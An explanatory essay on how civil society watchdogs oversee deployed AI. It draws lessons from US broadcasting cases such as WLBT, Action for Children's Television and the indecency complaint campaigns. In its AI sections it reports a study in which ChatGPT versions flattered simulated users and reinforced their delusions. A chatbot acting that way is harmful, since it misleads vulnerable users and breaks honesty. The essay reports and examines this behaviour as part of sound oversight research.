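# Civil Society Watchdogs and the Oversight of Deployed AI

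## What a watchdog does, and how its findings can change a company's conduct

A civil society watchdog is a non-governmental group that monitors a company's conduct, judges it against a standard and publishes the result to try to change that conduct. Such groups have monitored American broadcasters since the 1950s and online platforms such as Facebook since the 2010s, and they have tested chatbots and image generators since 2023. With AI, they focus on deployed behaviour, meaning what a system does for real users after release rather than in the developer's tests beforehand.

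Tests before release miss a lot. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that harm depends on how people use a system and which tools they connect to it, and that a developer cannot foresee all of this. They also observed that monitoring AI after release fell mostly to civil society, which had limited capacity and restricted access to company data. A watchdog cannot search an office, demand a log or impose a fine, so it achieves most of its results by getting others to act.

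### How a watchdog differs from other overseers

Several other bodies do similar work, but they differ mainly in who pays them and what they can compel companies to do. A regulator acts under a statute and can usually penalise companies. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of who audits AI systems and to what effect, includes the example of Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Some public bodies cannot penalise companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes influential guidance on AI risk but cannot make any company follow it.

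A paid auditor works under contract to the company it examines. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its tools and decided what the audit would cover. HireVue later announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but Birhane and colleagues point out that it did so only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. ORCAA presumably saw more of the software than the advocacy group did. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that some people call a consultant paid by the company a "third party" auditor, although the payment makes it doubtful that the work counts as external oversight.

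Watchdogs resemble journalists, and the European Court of Human Rights treated them similarly in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016). The Court said that a non-governmental group that draws attention to matters of public interest plays a watchdog role similar in importance to that of the press. Such a group deserves similar protection and has the same duty to act in good faith and provide accurate information. In that case, a Hungarian human rights group had asked police departments which lawyers they appointed to defend suspects, and how often. Two departments refused, and the Court found that the refusal interfered with the group's freedom of expression. The Court's reasoning concerns information held by the state, which includes the police, so it gives watchdogs no comparable claim to a private company's files.

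After publishing its findings, a newspaper can move on to its next story, but a watchdog exists to press a demand, so it files complaints, lobbies and sues. For instance, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) won an injunction that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut the welfare payments of people with developmental disabilities. Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists' audits had the most impact of any group they studied, and that civil society's audits often had significant impact too. They based this on two celebrated newsrooms and six prominent organisations, so it probably overstates the impact of journalists and civil society groups in general.

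Finally, a company may set up its own overseer. Meta's Oversight Board rules on individual decisions to remove or keep content on Meta's platforms. Its rulings bind the company, but its broader recommendations do not. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of the Board defends its independence but concedes that Meta chose many of the first members and remains the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The same article lists civil society watchdogs as a separate layer of oversight, which seems right, because a watchdog has no binding power but can exist without anyone's permission.

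### The five steps, and how each can fail

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the actor cannot face consequences, it is only providing information. Bovens was writing about public bodies in Europe, but the definition also applies to companies. By this definition, most watchdogs are incomplete forums, because they can judge a company but often cannot sanction it. Bovens writes that even official ombudsmen can expose mismanagement but usually have to leave enforcement to parliament.

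A watchdog therefore has to borrow the power to turn a finding into a consequence. A source of such power is called a lever, and the usual ones are publicity, advertisers, regulators, courts, legislatures and the company's own promises. Watchdog oversight has five steps: the group observes what the company does, judges it against a standard, publishes the result, uses a lever, and later checks whether the change lasted.

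Observation fails when a watchdog sees too little, or sees something other than what users get. For example, researchers who pose as a 13-year-old to test ChatGPT's protections learn how the system treats that invented child, but the test can't show how closely the invented child resembles real children.

The standard a watchdog applies can be too vague or too narrow. Birhane and colleagues found auditors using everything from general ethical principles to numerical thresholds such as the four-fifths rule in American hiring, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a warning sign of discrimination. A numerical threshold is harder for a company to dispute than a principle, but the company can meet it and advertise the result. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a test method it attributed to the ACLU.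 Raji and colleagues observe that this did not address the legal actions over how Clearview had obtained the faces. A company's own published rules are often the most useful standard because the company cannot easily disown them.

After a watchdog publishes its findings, the most common failure is probably that the company doesn't respond. Outside auditors struggle for legitimacy and visibility, according to Birhane and colleagues, and companies can ignore them completely. If a company does respond, it may attack the method or retaliate against the group. Watchdogs do better when they name a particular product and ask for a particular change. Their reports also have to be accurate, since a company can use one wrong count to draw attention away from the finding.

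A way of putting pressure on a company fails if whoever controls it lacks the authority or the will to use it. The watchdog may also have no right to approach that person or body. Viewers who challenged the licence of WLBT, a Mississippi television station, in the 1960s first had to win standing, the legal right to bring a case or take part in a proceeding. Some kinds of pressure also work better on some businesses than on others. A threat to advertising revenue matters more to a social network than to a chatbot that earns its money from subscriptions.

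The last step, going back a year later, is the easiest to skip because it costs nearly as much as the original work and is less newsworthy, especially if nothing has changed. A group that skips it cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem for good or fixed only the examples in the group's report.

### Why observation gets harder from broadcast to feed to chatbot

A television broadcast is public and the same for everyone who receives it. A few volunteers can record and log a week of programmes, and if the station disputes their account, a regulator can watch the same programmes.

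A social media platform personalises each user's feed of posts and advertisements, so no one outside the company sees more than a small part of what it shows. Watchdogs and reporters have worked around this by asking users for help. The Markup, an American news outlet, investigated discriminatory advertising with data that people donated from their own Facebook accounts through its Citizen Browser project. This method is slower and more expensive than recording a broadcast, and the volunteers may not be representative of all users. But each post or advertisement is still fixed, so two people can look at it and agree on what it says.

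Chatbot conversations are private, and people put things into them that they would not post anywhere. Stein and colleagues therefore consider consent-based donation and privacy-preserving analysis the only acceptable ways to study real use directly. The system also generates each answer afresh, so the same question can produce a different reply an hour later. A single shocking transcript proves that the system can produce such a reply but is very weak evidence of how often it does. A watchdog needs many trials to estimate that frequency, so it mostly studies conversations it has staged itself.

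What a watchdog can find also depends on the kind of access it has. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the tester inspect a model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and internal test results allow much stronger scrutiny. Watchdogs almost always have only black-box access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the necessary minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about how the particular system behaves.

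That argument holds only if the tester queries the product that people use. Most people use a chatbot in an app or on a website, but researchers tend to prefer the API, the developer interface through which software sends prompts to a model, because it lets them run thousands of trials cheaply. The app may add hidden instructions, filters and memory that the API lacks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects results by running 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two versions of ChatGPT. Half ran through the API and half in the chat interface, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand. A second AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusion, and the research assistants graded each reply for faults such as flattery and reinforcing the delusion. The older version, ChatGPT-4o, scored nearly twice as badly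 through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 scored worse in the chat interface, by a smaller margin, so testers cannot apply a single correction to API results.

Fourteen conversations per condition is a small sample, and the graders agreed with one another only moderately. A larger study found smaller gaps in the same direction. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. An API test is therefore useful to a watchdog as a first look, but a claim about what users see needs trials in the app.

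Companies also change their systems without saying so. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not disclose. A new filter or a revised hidden instruction is enough, even if the model's weights stay the same. None of the nine providers examined in the paper published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now in service is the one its safety documents describe. Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has done this several times with "deepseek-chat", a name it has used since May 2024.

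Kirgis and colleagues ran into this problem. An earlier round of the same test, in August 2025, found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in ChatGPT-5 through the API. In October, under the same model name, the ratio had reversed. A watchdog that published in August and tested again in October could easily have credited its own report with the improvement, and could not have known whether the improvement would last until November.

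### Four questions to put to any case

Claims that a watchdog changed a company's behaviour vary widely in strength. To assess one, it helps to ask what the group could see, who had the power to make the company change, what change can fairly be attributed to the group, and whether that change lasted.

The public record is usually enough to answer the first two questions. Attributing a change to a watchdog is much harder, because pressures tend to arrive together and companies rarely credit their critics. In the chat interface, Kirgis and colleagues found about a third as much bad behaviour in ChatGPT-5 as in ChatGPT-4o. The improvement followed press coverage, public backlash and lawsuits over chatbots that had fed users' delusions. They conclude, reasonably, that the company's choices influence such behaviour, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement came from the lawsuits,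 the reporting or work already under way. Timing alone is weak evidence of a watchdog's influence. An order from a court or regulator that relies on the watchdog's findings would be good evidence, as would a change that closely matches its demand and appears at the company it named but not at that company's rivals.

A watchdog's influence can also be underestimated. Bovens points out that actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust in advance, so some of that influence leaves no trace. This effect is probably real, but it is a poor basis for crediting any one group, since every group can claim it.

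Whether a change lasts depends largely on who can undo it. A company needs the consent of a court or regulator to escape a binding order, but it can withdraw a voluntary promise on its own. The article in Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, all but removed from its safety policy a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors raced ahead.

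### Partisan capture and company money

Partisan capture is the use of a watchdog, or of the channel that hears its complaints, to serve one political side. It takes three forms. Officials may favour some complainants, acting quickly on an ally's complaint while neglecting a similar one from an opponent. They may punish other complainants, for instance by investigating them. Or the watchdog itself may serve a side, being lenient with companies its supporters like and changing its standard for those they dislike. Detecting favouritism by officials requires comparing how they treated complaints of similar merit, while detecting it in a watchdog requires checking which companies it tests and whether its standard stays the same.

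People have long suspected watchdogs of taking sides. The Christian Science Monitor's *Holding NGOs to Account* (2004) described a new website for scrutinising non-governmental groups, many of which the newspaper placed on the political left. The website's founders, the think tank American Enterprise Institute and the conservative legal group the Federalist Society, had political leanings too. A group's politics do not make its findings false. If it counts how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, others can check the count by repeating the test. But silent updates and private conversations make such tests difficult to repeat. When outsiders cannot rerun a test, they have to rely more on the group's reputation for fairness, so an accusation of bias does more damage.

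Dependence on company money is a separate risk, even where politics plays no part. Nonprofit Quarterly's *watchdog or lapdog* describes the problem among groups that monitor charitable foundations. These groups rely largely on foundation grants, and a foundation that dislikes their criticism can stop funding them. An AI watchdog that accepts a developer's grants or free access to its models is in much the same position. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality unless the incentives are right. A group that fears for its funding can leave the funder's products untested, so the damage may never show in a published report. Readers can look for that gap only if the group discloses who pays it and which products it has chosen to test.

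## Viewers' groups at the US broadcasting regulator: the WLBT licence case and children's television

In the 1960s an American television station had to renew its licence with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) every three years, and the FCC could grant a renewal only if it found that renewal would serve the public interest. Opponents could file a petition to deny, which formally asked the FCC to refuse a licence or its renewal. In practice the FCC accepted these petitions only from businesses with money at stake and broadcasters whose signals would suffer interference. The United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, got that restriction overturned in a case against WLBT, the NBC affiliate in Jackson, Mississippi. The church paid for the case itself, so it did not depend on the industry it was challenging.

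### The station and its Black viewers

More than 40% of WLBT's audience was Black, but the station employed no Black people on or off camera, as Mills (2004) recounts in *Changing Channels*. It broadcast Sunday services from a white church but none from Black churches. In 1962 its manager, Fred Beard, went on air to oppose the admission of James Meredith as the University of Mississippi's first Black student. Medgar Evers, who led the Mississippi staff of the civil rights organisation NAACP, began asking in 1957 for airtime to answer one-sided programmes. WLBT finally let him speak on air in May 1963, a few weeks before a gunman killed him.

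Evers could invoke the FCC's Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. But the FCC took complaints one at a time. Judge Burger (1966), in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC*, traces complaints against WLBT back to 1955, when the station allegedly cut off a network programme featuring the NAACP's chief lawyer and showed a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". The FCC delayed the station's 1958 renewal over such complaints, then granted the usual three years because it considered the failures isolated. A viewer who had complained about a single programme could hardly rebut that, because showing a pattern required someone to watch everything the station broadcast.

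### A week of monitoring

Everett Parker, the head of the church's Office of Communication, trained a group of white Jackson residents, who monitored WLBT from 1 to 7 March 1964, the week the station applied for renewal. In a 2008 interview, reprinted in Democracy Now!'s *Remembering Everett Parker* (2015), Parker said that one family lent its glassed-in porch and that he deliberately avoided learning the monitors' names so that he could not reveal them when he testified. Years later, he said, local men remembered the television sets going into the house, worked out who the family was and drove it out of Jackson. Parker was 95 when he told this story and got other parts of the case wrong, including the length of WLBT's second renewal, so the details are uncertain.

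Black people took part in only two of the local programmes the monitors listed, according to the FCC's *In re Application of Lamar Life Broadcasting Co* (1968). One was "Voice of Good Will", a 15-minute religious programme broadcast at 6:45 in the morning. In April 1964 the church's office and two Mississippi civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and the Reverend Robert L. T. Smith, petitioned the FCC to deny the renewal. They argued that WLBT gave Black people far less exposure than white people, treated them disrespectfully, aired only one side of the argument over segregation and ran too many commercials.

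The church soon planned to repeat the exercise on a larger scale. *TV-Radio Observing and Monitoring* (Mack, 1965), a memo from Parker's office, set out a procedure for nine Southern states with 118 television stations. Unpaid observers would first watch each station for about 30 days and note specific practices, such as denying Black people the titles "Mr" and "Mrs". A committee of local citizens would then take the findings to the station and ask it to change. If it refused or broke its promise, paid monitors would record an entire week, without telling the station which one, and the office would take the results to the FCC. This reserved the expensive work for stations that had already passed up a chance to reform, and meant that they could not claim ignorance.

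### Why the court let viewers in

The FCC dismissed the WLBT petition by four votes to two. It reasoned that the petitioners had suffered no injury that set them apart from the general public, and that admitting the public would give it more work than it could handle. It still considered their evidence, and found it a "close question" whether to hold a hearing. It renewed the licence for one year instead of three, on condition that WLBT obey the Fairness Doctrine and "immediately cease discriminatory programming patterns". It justified the renewal by saying that Jackson urgently needed a well-run station during a racial crisis. Henry Geller, the FCC lawyer who wrote the decision, had argued internally for a hearing and later called the outcome "totally wrong", as Mills reports.

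The church appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, which reversed the FCC in March 1966. Burger, who became Chief Justice of the United States three years later, began his opinion with the law on standing. Courts had granted standing to businesses facing economic injury and stations facing interference, each time over the FCC's objection, but had never limited it to these two groups. They had admitted these businesses as representatives of the public interest before the FCC, because a company with something to lose might be the only party willing to contest a bad decision.

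Burger argued that this reasoning applied at least as well to viewers. Under the FCC's approach, a manufacturer that competed with a station's owner only in selling appliances could oppose a licence, while the station's audience could not. Courts already allowed electricity customers, transit passengers and margarine buyers to challenge regulators' decisions.

The FCC replied that Congress had given it the job of protecting the public. Burger answered by citing the FCC's admission that it could not monitor thousands of stations and its record on WLBT, where years of complaints had left it "virtually unmoved". Rival stations were a poor substitute for viewers because they might prefer a weak competitor or hope for the same leniency at their own renewal. By the time the station's licence came up for renewal, viewers had watched it for at least three years and could compare its promises with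 its record.

The right Burger recognised was limited. The FCC had to admit one or more responsible representatives of the community, such as churches, unions or civic associations, but could write rules to keep out frivolous or duplicate challenges. These groups could argue only for the public interest, not private claims. Burger's argument also relied on broadcasters' free and exclusive use of a scarce public resource. He wrote that a newspaper could run on its owner's whims, but a broadcast licence was "a public trust subject to termination for breach of duty". An AI developer holds no such licence, so the argument does not apply to it directly.

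The court also ordered a hearing on WLBT's record. It held that a history of misconduct of the kind alleged would rule out renewal as a matter of law, and that the FCC could not renew the licence anyway in the hope that the station would improve.

### The hearing, and the second reversal

The hearing took place in Jackson in May 1967 before FCC examiner Jay Kyle. The FCC had put the burden of proof on the challengers for the two central questions: whether WLBT had aired opposing views and whether it had given significant local groups access. The appeals court had said it understood this to mean only that the challengers must present evidence first, but Kyle required them to prove their case in full.

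That requirement was nearly impossible to meet. In their dissent from the FCC's 1968 decision, commissioners Kenneth Cox and Nicholas Johnson drew on an argument Cox had made earlier. Viewers could testify that they had heard the segregationist side and that the station had refused them time to reply, but they could not show that the station had never aired a reply while they weren't watching. The station could settle the point because it held the logs and scripts. Outsiders who test a chatbot have the same problem when only the company has the record of what the chatbot told its users.

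Kyle applied the rule severely. The Reverend Edwin King testified that he was watching a 1963 NBC programme when it vanished from the screen, just as it reached a sit-in at the Woolworth's lunch counter in Jackson. When he telephoned the station, a man who refused to give his name said that WLBT had cut it off on purpose. Kyle struck out that reply as hearsay and later wrote that there was "not one iota of evidence" for the allegation. He also refused to hear evidence about the Freedom Bookstore, a WLBT advertiser that the challengers called segregationist, and the FCC majority then found that the record contained no evidence of the bookstore's politics.

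Kyle called the monitoring study "worthless", and the FCC agreed that it had little value. The majority objected that the main exhibit summarised selected local programmes without analysing whether they served Black viewers. The criticism had some merit, since the study covered only one week out of three years and the woman who prepared the exhibits had never lived in Jackson. But the station could have used its own records to show that the week was unusual, and it did not. The dissenters pointed out that no citizens' group could afford to monitor for a full year.

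The FCC renewed the licence for a full term by five votes to two. It found only one proven breach of the Fairness Doctrine, a run of advertisements in September 1962 in which the segregationist Citizens' Council blamed Communists for racial unrest. Since the petition, WLBT had added Black religious programmes, brought Black teenagers onto a local youth show and stopped using racial slurs on air, and the FCC gave it credit for these improvements. Cox and Johnson objected that any station would improve once its licence was in danger, and that rewarding this would make the rules meaningless.

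In June 1969 the appeals court reversed the FCC again. Burger (1969) held in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* that the station had to prove it deserved renewal. He compared the challengers to witnesses who bring evidence to a prosecutor, and said the FCC should then have done its own investigation. Instead, after complaining for years that it could not monitor stations, the FCC had dismissed the challengers' seven days of monitoring, which used no public money. Burger concluded that the FCC's conduct was "beyond repair", vacated the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applications for the channel.

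The court did not find that WLBT had broken the Fairness Doctrine, and it left the owner, Lamar Life Broadcasting, free to reapply. Beard complained to Mills that the station had been "tried, found innocent and lost". This is partly fair as a description of the procedure, since the FCC had twice ruled for the station and the court blamed the FCC more than the owner. But the burden was on the licensee to prove that renewal would serve the public, and in over six years WLBT had never done so.

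### How the station changed

The FCC's *In Re Application of Lamar Life Broadcasting Co* (1970) left Lamar in charge of WLBT until the FCC could choose a temporary operator, and let it keep the profits in the meantime. In June 1971 a non-profit group with a racially integrated board, Communications Improvement, took over. It soon dismissed the manager it had inherited and hired William Dilday, the first Black station manager in the country. Reporters began covering stories that WLBT never had before, and the station later won a Peabody award for exposing a state legislator's conflicts of interest. Five groups competed for the permanent licence until they agreed to merge. The FCC approved the merged group, which had majority Black ownership, in December 1979, more than fifteen years after the petition. Henry, who had signed the petition, became the group's chairman.

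The evidence that the challengers caused these changes is unusually good. Burger thought the FCC might well have renewed the licence routinely in 1964 without them. The FCC ruled against them but conceded that the improvements up to 1968 were "due in no small part to their efforts". The civil rights movement was also changing Southern institutions, and Burger acknowledged that wider public opinion might have influenced the FCC, but neither explains why this particular owner lost its channel. The new ownership lasted until 2000, when the station merged into a chain because, according to its chief executive, it could no longer compete with larger companies for programmes and advertising.

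### Petitions, settlements and the objection to them

Burger had expected the cost of proceedings to keep challenges few, and no new group joined the WLBT hearing. But in the 1970s, as the FCC had feared, citizens' groups filed hundreds of petitions to deny, often against several stations in one city at once. The FCC rejected most of them without a hearing, and only a handful of stations lost a licence. In 1975 the FCC refused to renew the licences of Alabama's public television network because of its treatment of Black viewers, but it let the network apply again, and the network stayed on the air.

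Petitions achieved more through bargaining. A station that faced one could expect legal bills, delay and trouble selling the business, even if it was likely to win. In 1969 KTAL, a station serving Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, settled with local Black groups that the United Church of Christ had advised. It promised to hire Black reporters and consult the community regularly, and the groups withdrew their petition. Other stations signed similar agreements. According to Mills, the WLBT precedent led to the rise of public interest law firms that negotiated for such groups, and made it very hard for the FCC to refuse the church's request for equal employment rules.

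Broadcasters objected that these settlements let private groups control speech. The Communications Act forbids the FCC from censoring programmes, but a group could use the threat of an FCC proceeding to get changes that the FCC could not order. The hardest case was KTTV in Los Angeles, which agreed with a viewers' group in 1973 to stop showing a list of cartoons that the group considered too violent, including *Batman* and *Superman*, and to broadcast warnings before others.

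Defenders replied that a station could always refuse to sign and that the FCC already expected it to find out what its community needed, so an agreement to consult local groups or recruit more widely added little to its existing duties. That seems a good answer for a settlement like KTAL's, but a weak one for a list of banned programmes. The FCC drew roughly this line in 1975. It allowed agreements as long as the station kept final control over what it broadcast, and it rejected the KTTV agreement because the station had given away too much of that control.

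The FCC could also remove an unpopular voice from the air by taking away its licence. It refused to renew WXUR, a Pennsylvania radio station associated with the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire, partly because the station had broken the Fairness Doctrine. A council of churches took part in the case against the station. The appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972, in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. Chief Judge David Bazelon dissented, warning that the decision had deprived the public of access to information and ideas. Liberal churches opposed both WLBT and WXUR, and two cases are too few to tell whether the FCC would have been as strict with a station that leaned the other way.

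### Action for Children's Television

A group of mothers in Massachusetts founded Action for Children's Television in 1968, with Peggy Charren as its best-known leader. The group sought a rule for every station in the country, which could achieve more than challenging licences one by one but needed the FCC's agreement. In 1970 it petitioned the FCC to ban advertising from children's programmes and require each station to show at least 14 hours of them a week. The FCC invited comments and received more than 100,000, most in favour.

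The FCC's 1974 policy statement gave the group part of what it wanted. The FCC said that broadcasters had a special obligation to children and should make a meaningful effort to provide more programmes for them, including educational ones, but it set no minimum number of hours. On advertising, it relied largely on the limits of nine and a half minutes an hour at weekends and twelve on weekdays that the industry had accepted under pressure. It also disapproved of "host selling", in which a programme's presenter or characters promote products to its young viewers. Action for Children's Television went to court for binding rules and lost in 1977.

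In 1979 an FCC task force found that stations had mostly kept to the advertising limits but had not provided the additional educational programmes that the policy called for. The advertising limits were easier to check, because anyone could time whether a station had exceeded nine and a half minutes, while almost any schedule could pass as a "meaningful effort". The industry had also agreed to the advertising limits, so their precision may not fully explain the difference.

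Even these gains depended on who ran the FCC. Under Mark Fowler, whom President Reagan appointed as chairman in 1981, the FCC held that the market would serve children well enough. It declined to require children's programmes and in 1984 dropped its advertising guidelines. Action for Children's Television sued again, and in 1987 the appeals court ruled that the FCC had not adequately explained why it dropped the advertising limits for children's television. The ruling did not restore the limits, so the group turned to Congress, which passed a bill in 1988 that Reagan refused to sign.

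Congress tried again two years later, and the Children's Television Act of 1990 became law without President Bush's signature. It limited advertising in children's programmes to ten and a half minutes an hour at weekends and twelve on weekdays. It also required the FCC to consider whether a station had served children's educational and informational needs when its licence came up for renewal. After twenty years the group had won a requirement that a new FCC chairman could not simply cancel, though the weekend advertising limit was looser than the one the industry had accepted in the 1970s.

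Programming changed less than might be expected from the law. In 1992 the Center for Media Education, another advocacy group, examined stations' compliance reports to the FCC and found that some had listed cartoons such as *The Jetsons* and *G.I. Joe* as educational. Action for Children's Television closed that year, with its law in place, leaving others to check whether stations obeyed it. The FCC did not set a guideline of three hours of educational programmes a week until 1996. The guideline made hours easy to count, but people could still disagree about whether a programme taught children anything.

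### A council with only publicity

A group of foundations led by the Twentieth Century Fund set up the National News Council in 1973 to hear complaints about the accuracy and fairness of national news organisations. Its members, some of them journalists and some from the public, investigated each complaint and published a finding. The council had no power over broadcasting licences and did not want any, and it could not impose a fine or compel anyone to print a correction. People who complained had to give up the right to sue over the matter, to reassure editors that their cooperation would not help a future lawsuit.

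*The New York Times* refused to cooperate from the start, arguing that even a voluntary council could encourage regulation of the press. Some other newsrooms answered complaints, but few gave the findings much space. In the eleven years before it closed in 1984, the council ruled on roughly 240 complaints and upheld about a third, wholly or in part. It avoided the danger to free speech that critics saw in licence challenges. But it relied for publicity on the organisations it judged, which could keep its findings from the public by not reporting them.

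## Mass complaints to the regulator: indecency and news distortion

The FCC can fine a station, which the National News Council could not do, and anyone can ask for a fine by filling in a form. Unlike a petition to deny a licence, a complaint requires neither legal standing nor a lawyer, so a group with a long mailing list can produce thousands of complaints in a day.

### How a complaint works

The FCC waits for complaints, and its staff then decide whether a broadcast complained about could have broken a rule. If so, they can ask the station for its account and propose a fine, which the station can contest. The person who complained has no right to a hearing and may never get a ruling. A complaint about a national programme has to name a station that carried it, because the FCC licenses local stations and not the networks that supply their programmes (Michigan Public, 2025).

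One complaint is enough to start an indecency case. The Supreme Court's leading decision on broadcast indecency, *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), began with a complaint from a man who had heard George Carlin's routine about swear words on his car radio while driving with his young son. More complaints would not have changed whether the routine was legally indecent.

Complaint counts influence which cases officials take up, and members of Congress quote them. The indecency test is whether material is patently offensive by "contemporary community standards", and complaint counts are an unreliable guide to those standards because the people who complain are not a representative sample of the community. A high count may mean that a programme offended many viewers, or that one organisation ran an effective email campaign.

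### The Parents Television Council

L. Brent Bozell III, a conservative activist, founded the Parents Television Council in 1995 to campaign against sex, violence and swearing on television. His other organisation, the Media Research Center, had monitored entertainment programmes for liberal bias since 1989. The council's staff recorded prime-time television and logged the scenes they objected to. Members could then send the FCC a ready-written complaint through the council's website. The council also wrote to advertisers and threatened to challenge stations' licences.

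The FCC's figures for indecency complaints rose enormously over these years:

| Year | Complaints | Programmes complained about |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 111 | 111 |
| 2001 | 346 | 152 |
| 2002 | 13,922 | 389 |
| 2003 | 166,683 | 375 |
| 2004 | 1,405,419 | 314 |

Indecency complaints to the FCC grew a hundredfold between 2002 and 2004, while the number of programmes that attracted them fell. In February 2004 the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, cited more than 240,000 complaints in 2003 when he told Congress about the public's growing anger. That December the trade magazine *Mediaweek* reported an FCC estimate that the Parents Television Council had generated 99.8% of the 2003 complaints. For most of 2004 its share was 99.9%, excluding complaints about that year's Super Bowl.

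The FCC had also changed how it counted complaints. Adam Thierer of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank, pointed out in 2005 that the agency had once treated a batch of identical messages as a single complaint and now counted each one. Someone who wrote to several FCC offices could appear in the total several times.

Even a small count of complaints can mislead. In October 2004 the FCC proposed fining Fox stations nearly $1.2 million over a reality show, *Married by America*, and cited 159 complaints. The blogger Jeff Jarvis requested the letters under the Freedom of Information Act and received 90, from 23 people, almost all of whom had sent the same text. In 2008 the FCC cut the fine to $91,000 and applied it only to the 13 stations whose own viewers had complained. This was fairer to the other stations, but it gave campaigners a reason to recruit a complainant in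 every city.

The council's spokeswoman, Lara Mahaney, told *Mediaweek* that it should not matter where complaints came from, only whether the programme had broken the law. She was right about the law. Organised complaints are still complaints, and the people who sent them chose to do so. A church office organised the challenge to WLBT, and few people think less of that case because the viewers had help. But Powell was using the number of complaints to measure public opinion, and if one group generates 99.8% of them, the total mostly measures how active that group's members are.

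### What the indecency campaign achieved

The council's clearest success came from a case with few complaints. In January 2003 the singer Bono swore during NBC's live broadcast of the Golden Globe awards. The FCC received 234 complaints, all but 17 of them from people associated with the council. The FCC's staff rejected the complaints because Bono had used the word only fleetingly and not to describe a sexual act. The council appealed, and in March 2004 the commissioners overruled their staff and ruled that a single use of the word could be indecent. The appeal gave the commissioners the opportunity, but they were probably also responding to Congress, which by then was demanding action over the Super Bowl.

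At the end of CBS's half-time show on 1 February 2004, Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast for about half a second. About 540,000 complaints followed. The council reportedly generated some 65,000 of these, so most complaints did not come from its campaign. The FCC fined 20 CBS-owned stations $27,500 each, the maximum at the time, for a total of $550,000.

A federal appeals court threw out the fine in 2008, for reasons unrelated to the number of complaints. It held that the FCC had long tolerated fleeting material and could not penalise CBS under a stricter policy it announced only after the broadcast. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider. The appeals court reached the same result in 2011, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand in 2012.

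Congress was more receptive, and the House of Representatives voted in February 2005 to raise the maximum fine to $500,000. The Broadcast Decency Enforcement Act of 2005, which passed in June 2006, raised the maximum from $32,500 to $325,000 per violation, with a limit of $3 million for a continuing violation. The council had lobbied for higher fines, but after the Super Bowl Congress might well have raised them without that lobbying.

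Fear of fines affected programmes that the council had not objected to. In November 2004 more than 60 ABC affiliates refused to show *Saving Private Ryan* because they could not tell how the new policy would apply to the soldiers' swearing. The FCC had rejected a complaint about an earlier broadcast of the film.

The higher penalties are still law, but enforcement declined. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside penalties against Fox and ABC because the FCC had not given them fair notice of its stricter policy. By then about 1.5 million complaints were pending. The next year the FCC said it had cleared more than a million of them, largely by dismissing those that were too old or outside its authority. The council's donations fell from $4.7 million in 2007 to $1.6 million in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy and closed in October 2025. Audiences had moved to streaming services, which the indecency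 rules do not cover.

### Three complaints and a petition

The Center for American Rights, a conservative law firm, got the FCC's attention with three complaints. Two of them relied on the news distortion policy, under which the FCC can act against a station that deliberately falsifies or stages news. The policy does not cover bias or honest mistakes. The FCC has traditionally required evidence from outside the broadcast that the station meant to deceive, such as a memo or an insider's testimony, which few complainants have.

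The firm filed its first complaint in September 2024, two weeks after ABC hosted the presidential debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. It accused WPVI, ABC's station in Philadelphia, of favouring a candidate and asked for a reprimand. In October it accused WCBS in New York of news distortion, because CBS had broadcast different parts of one answer by Harris on two programmes. In November it complained about WNBC, also in New York, under the equal-time rule, which entitles rival candidates to comparable airtime on request. Harris had appeared on NBC's *Saturday Night Live* just before the election, and NBC had given Trump free airtime the following day.

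The FCC already had a petition about another Philadelphia station, Fox's WTXF. In July 2023, the Media and Democracy Project, which calls itself nonpartisan, had asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the group argued that WTXF had rebroadcast "knowingly false narratives about the 2020 election" from Fox's cable channel. It relied heavily on a defamation case that Dominion, a maker of voting machines, had brought against Fox. The judge had found that Fox News's statements about Dominion were false, and Fox had paid $787.5 million to settle.

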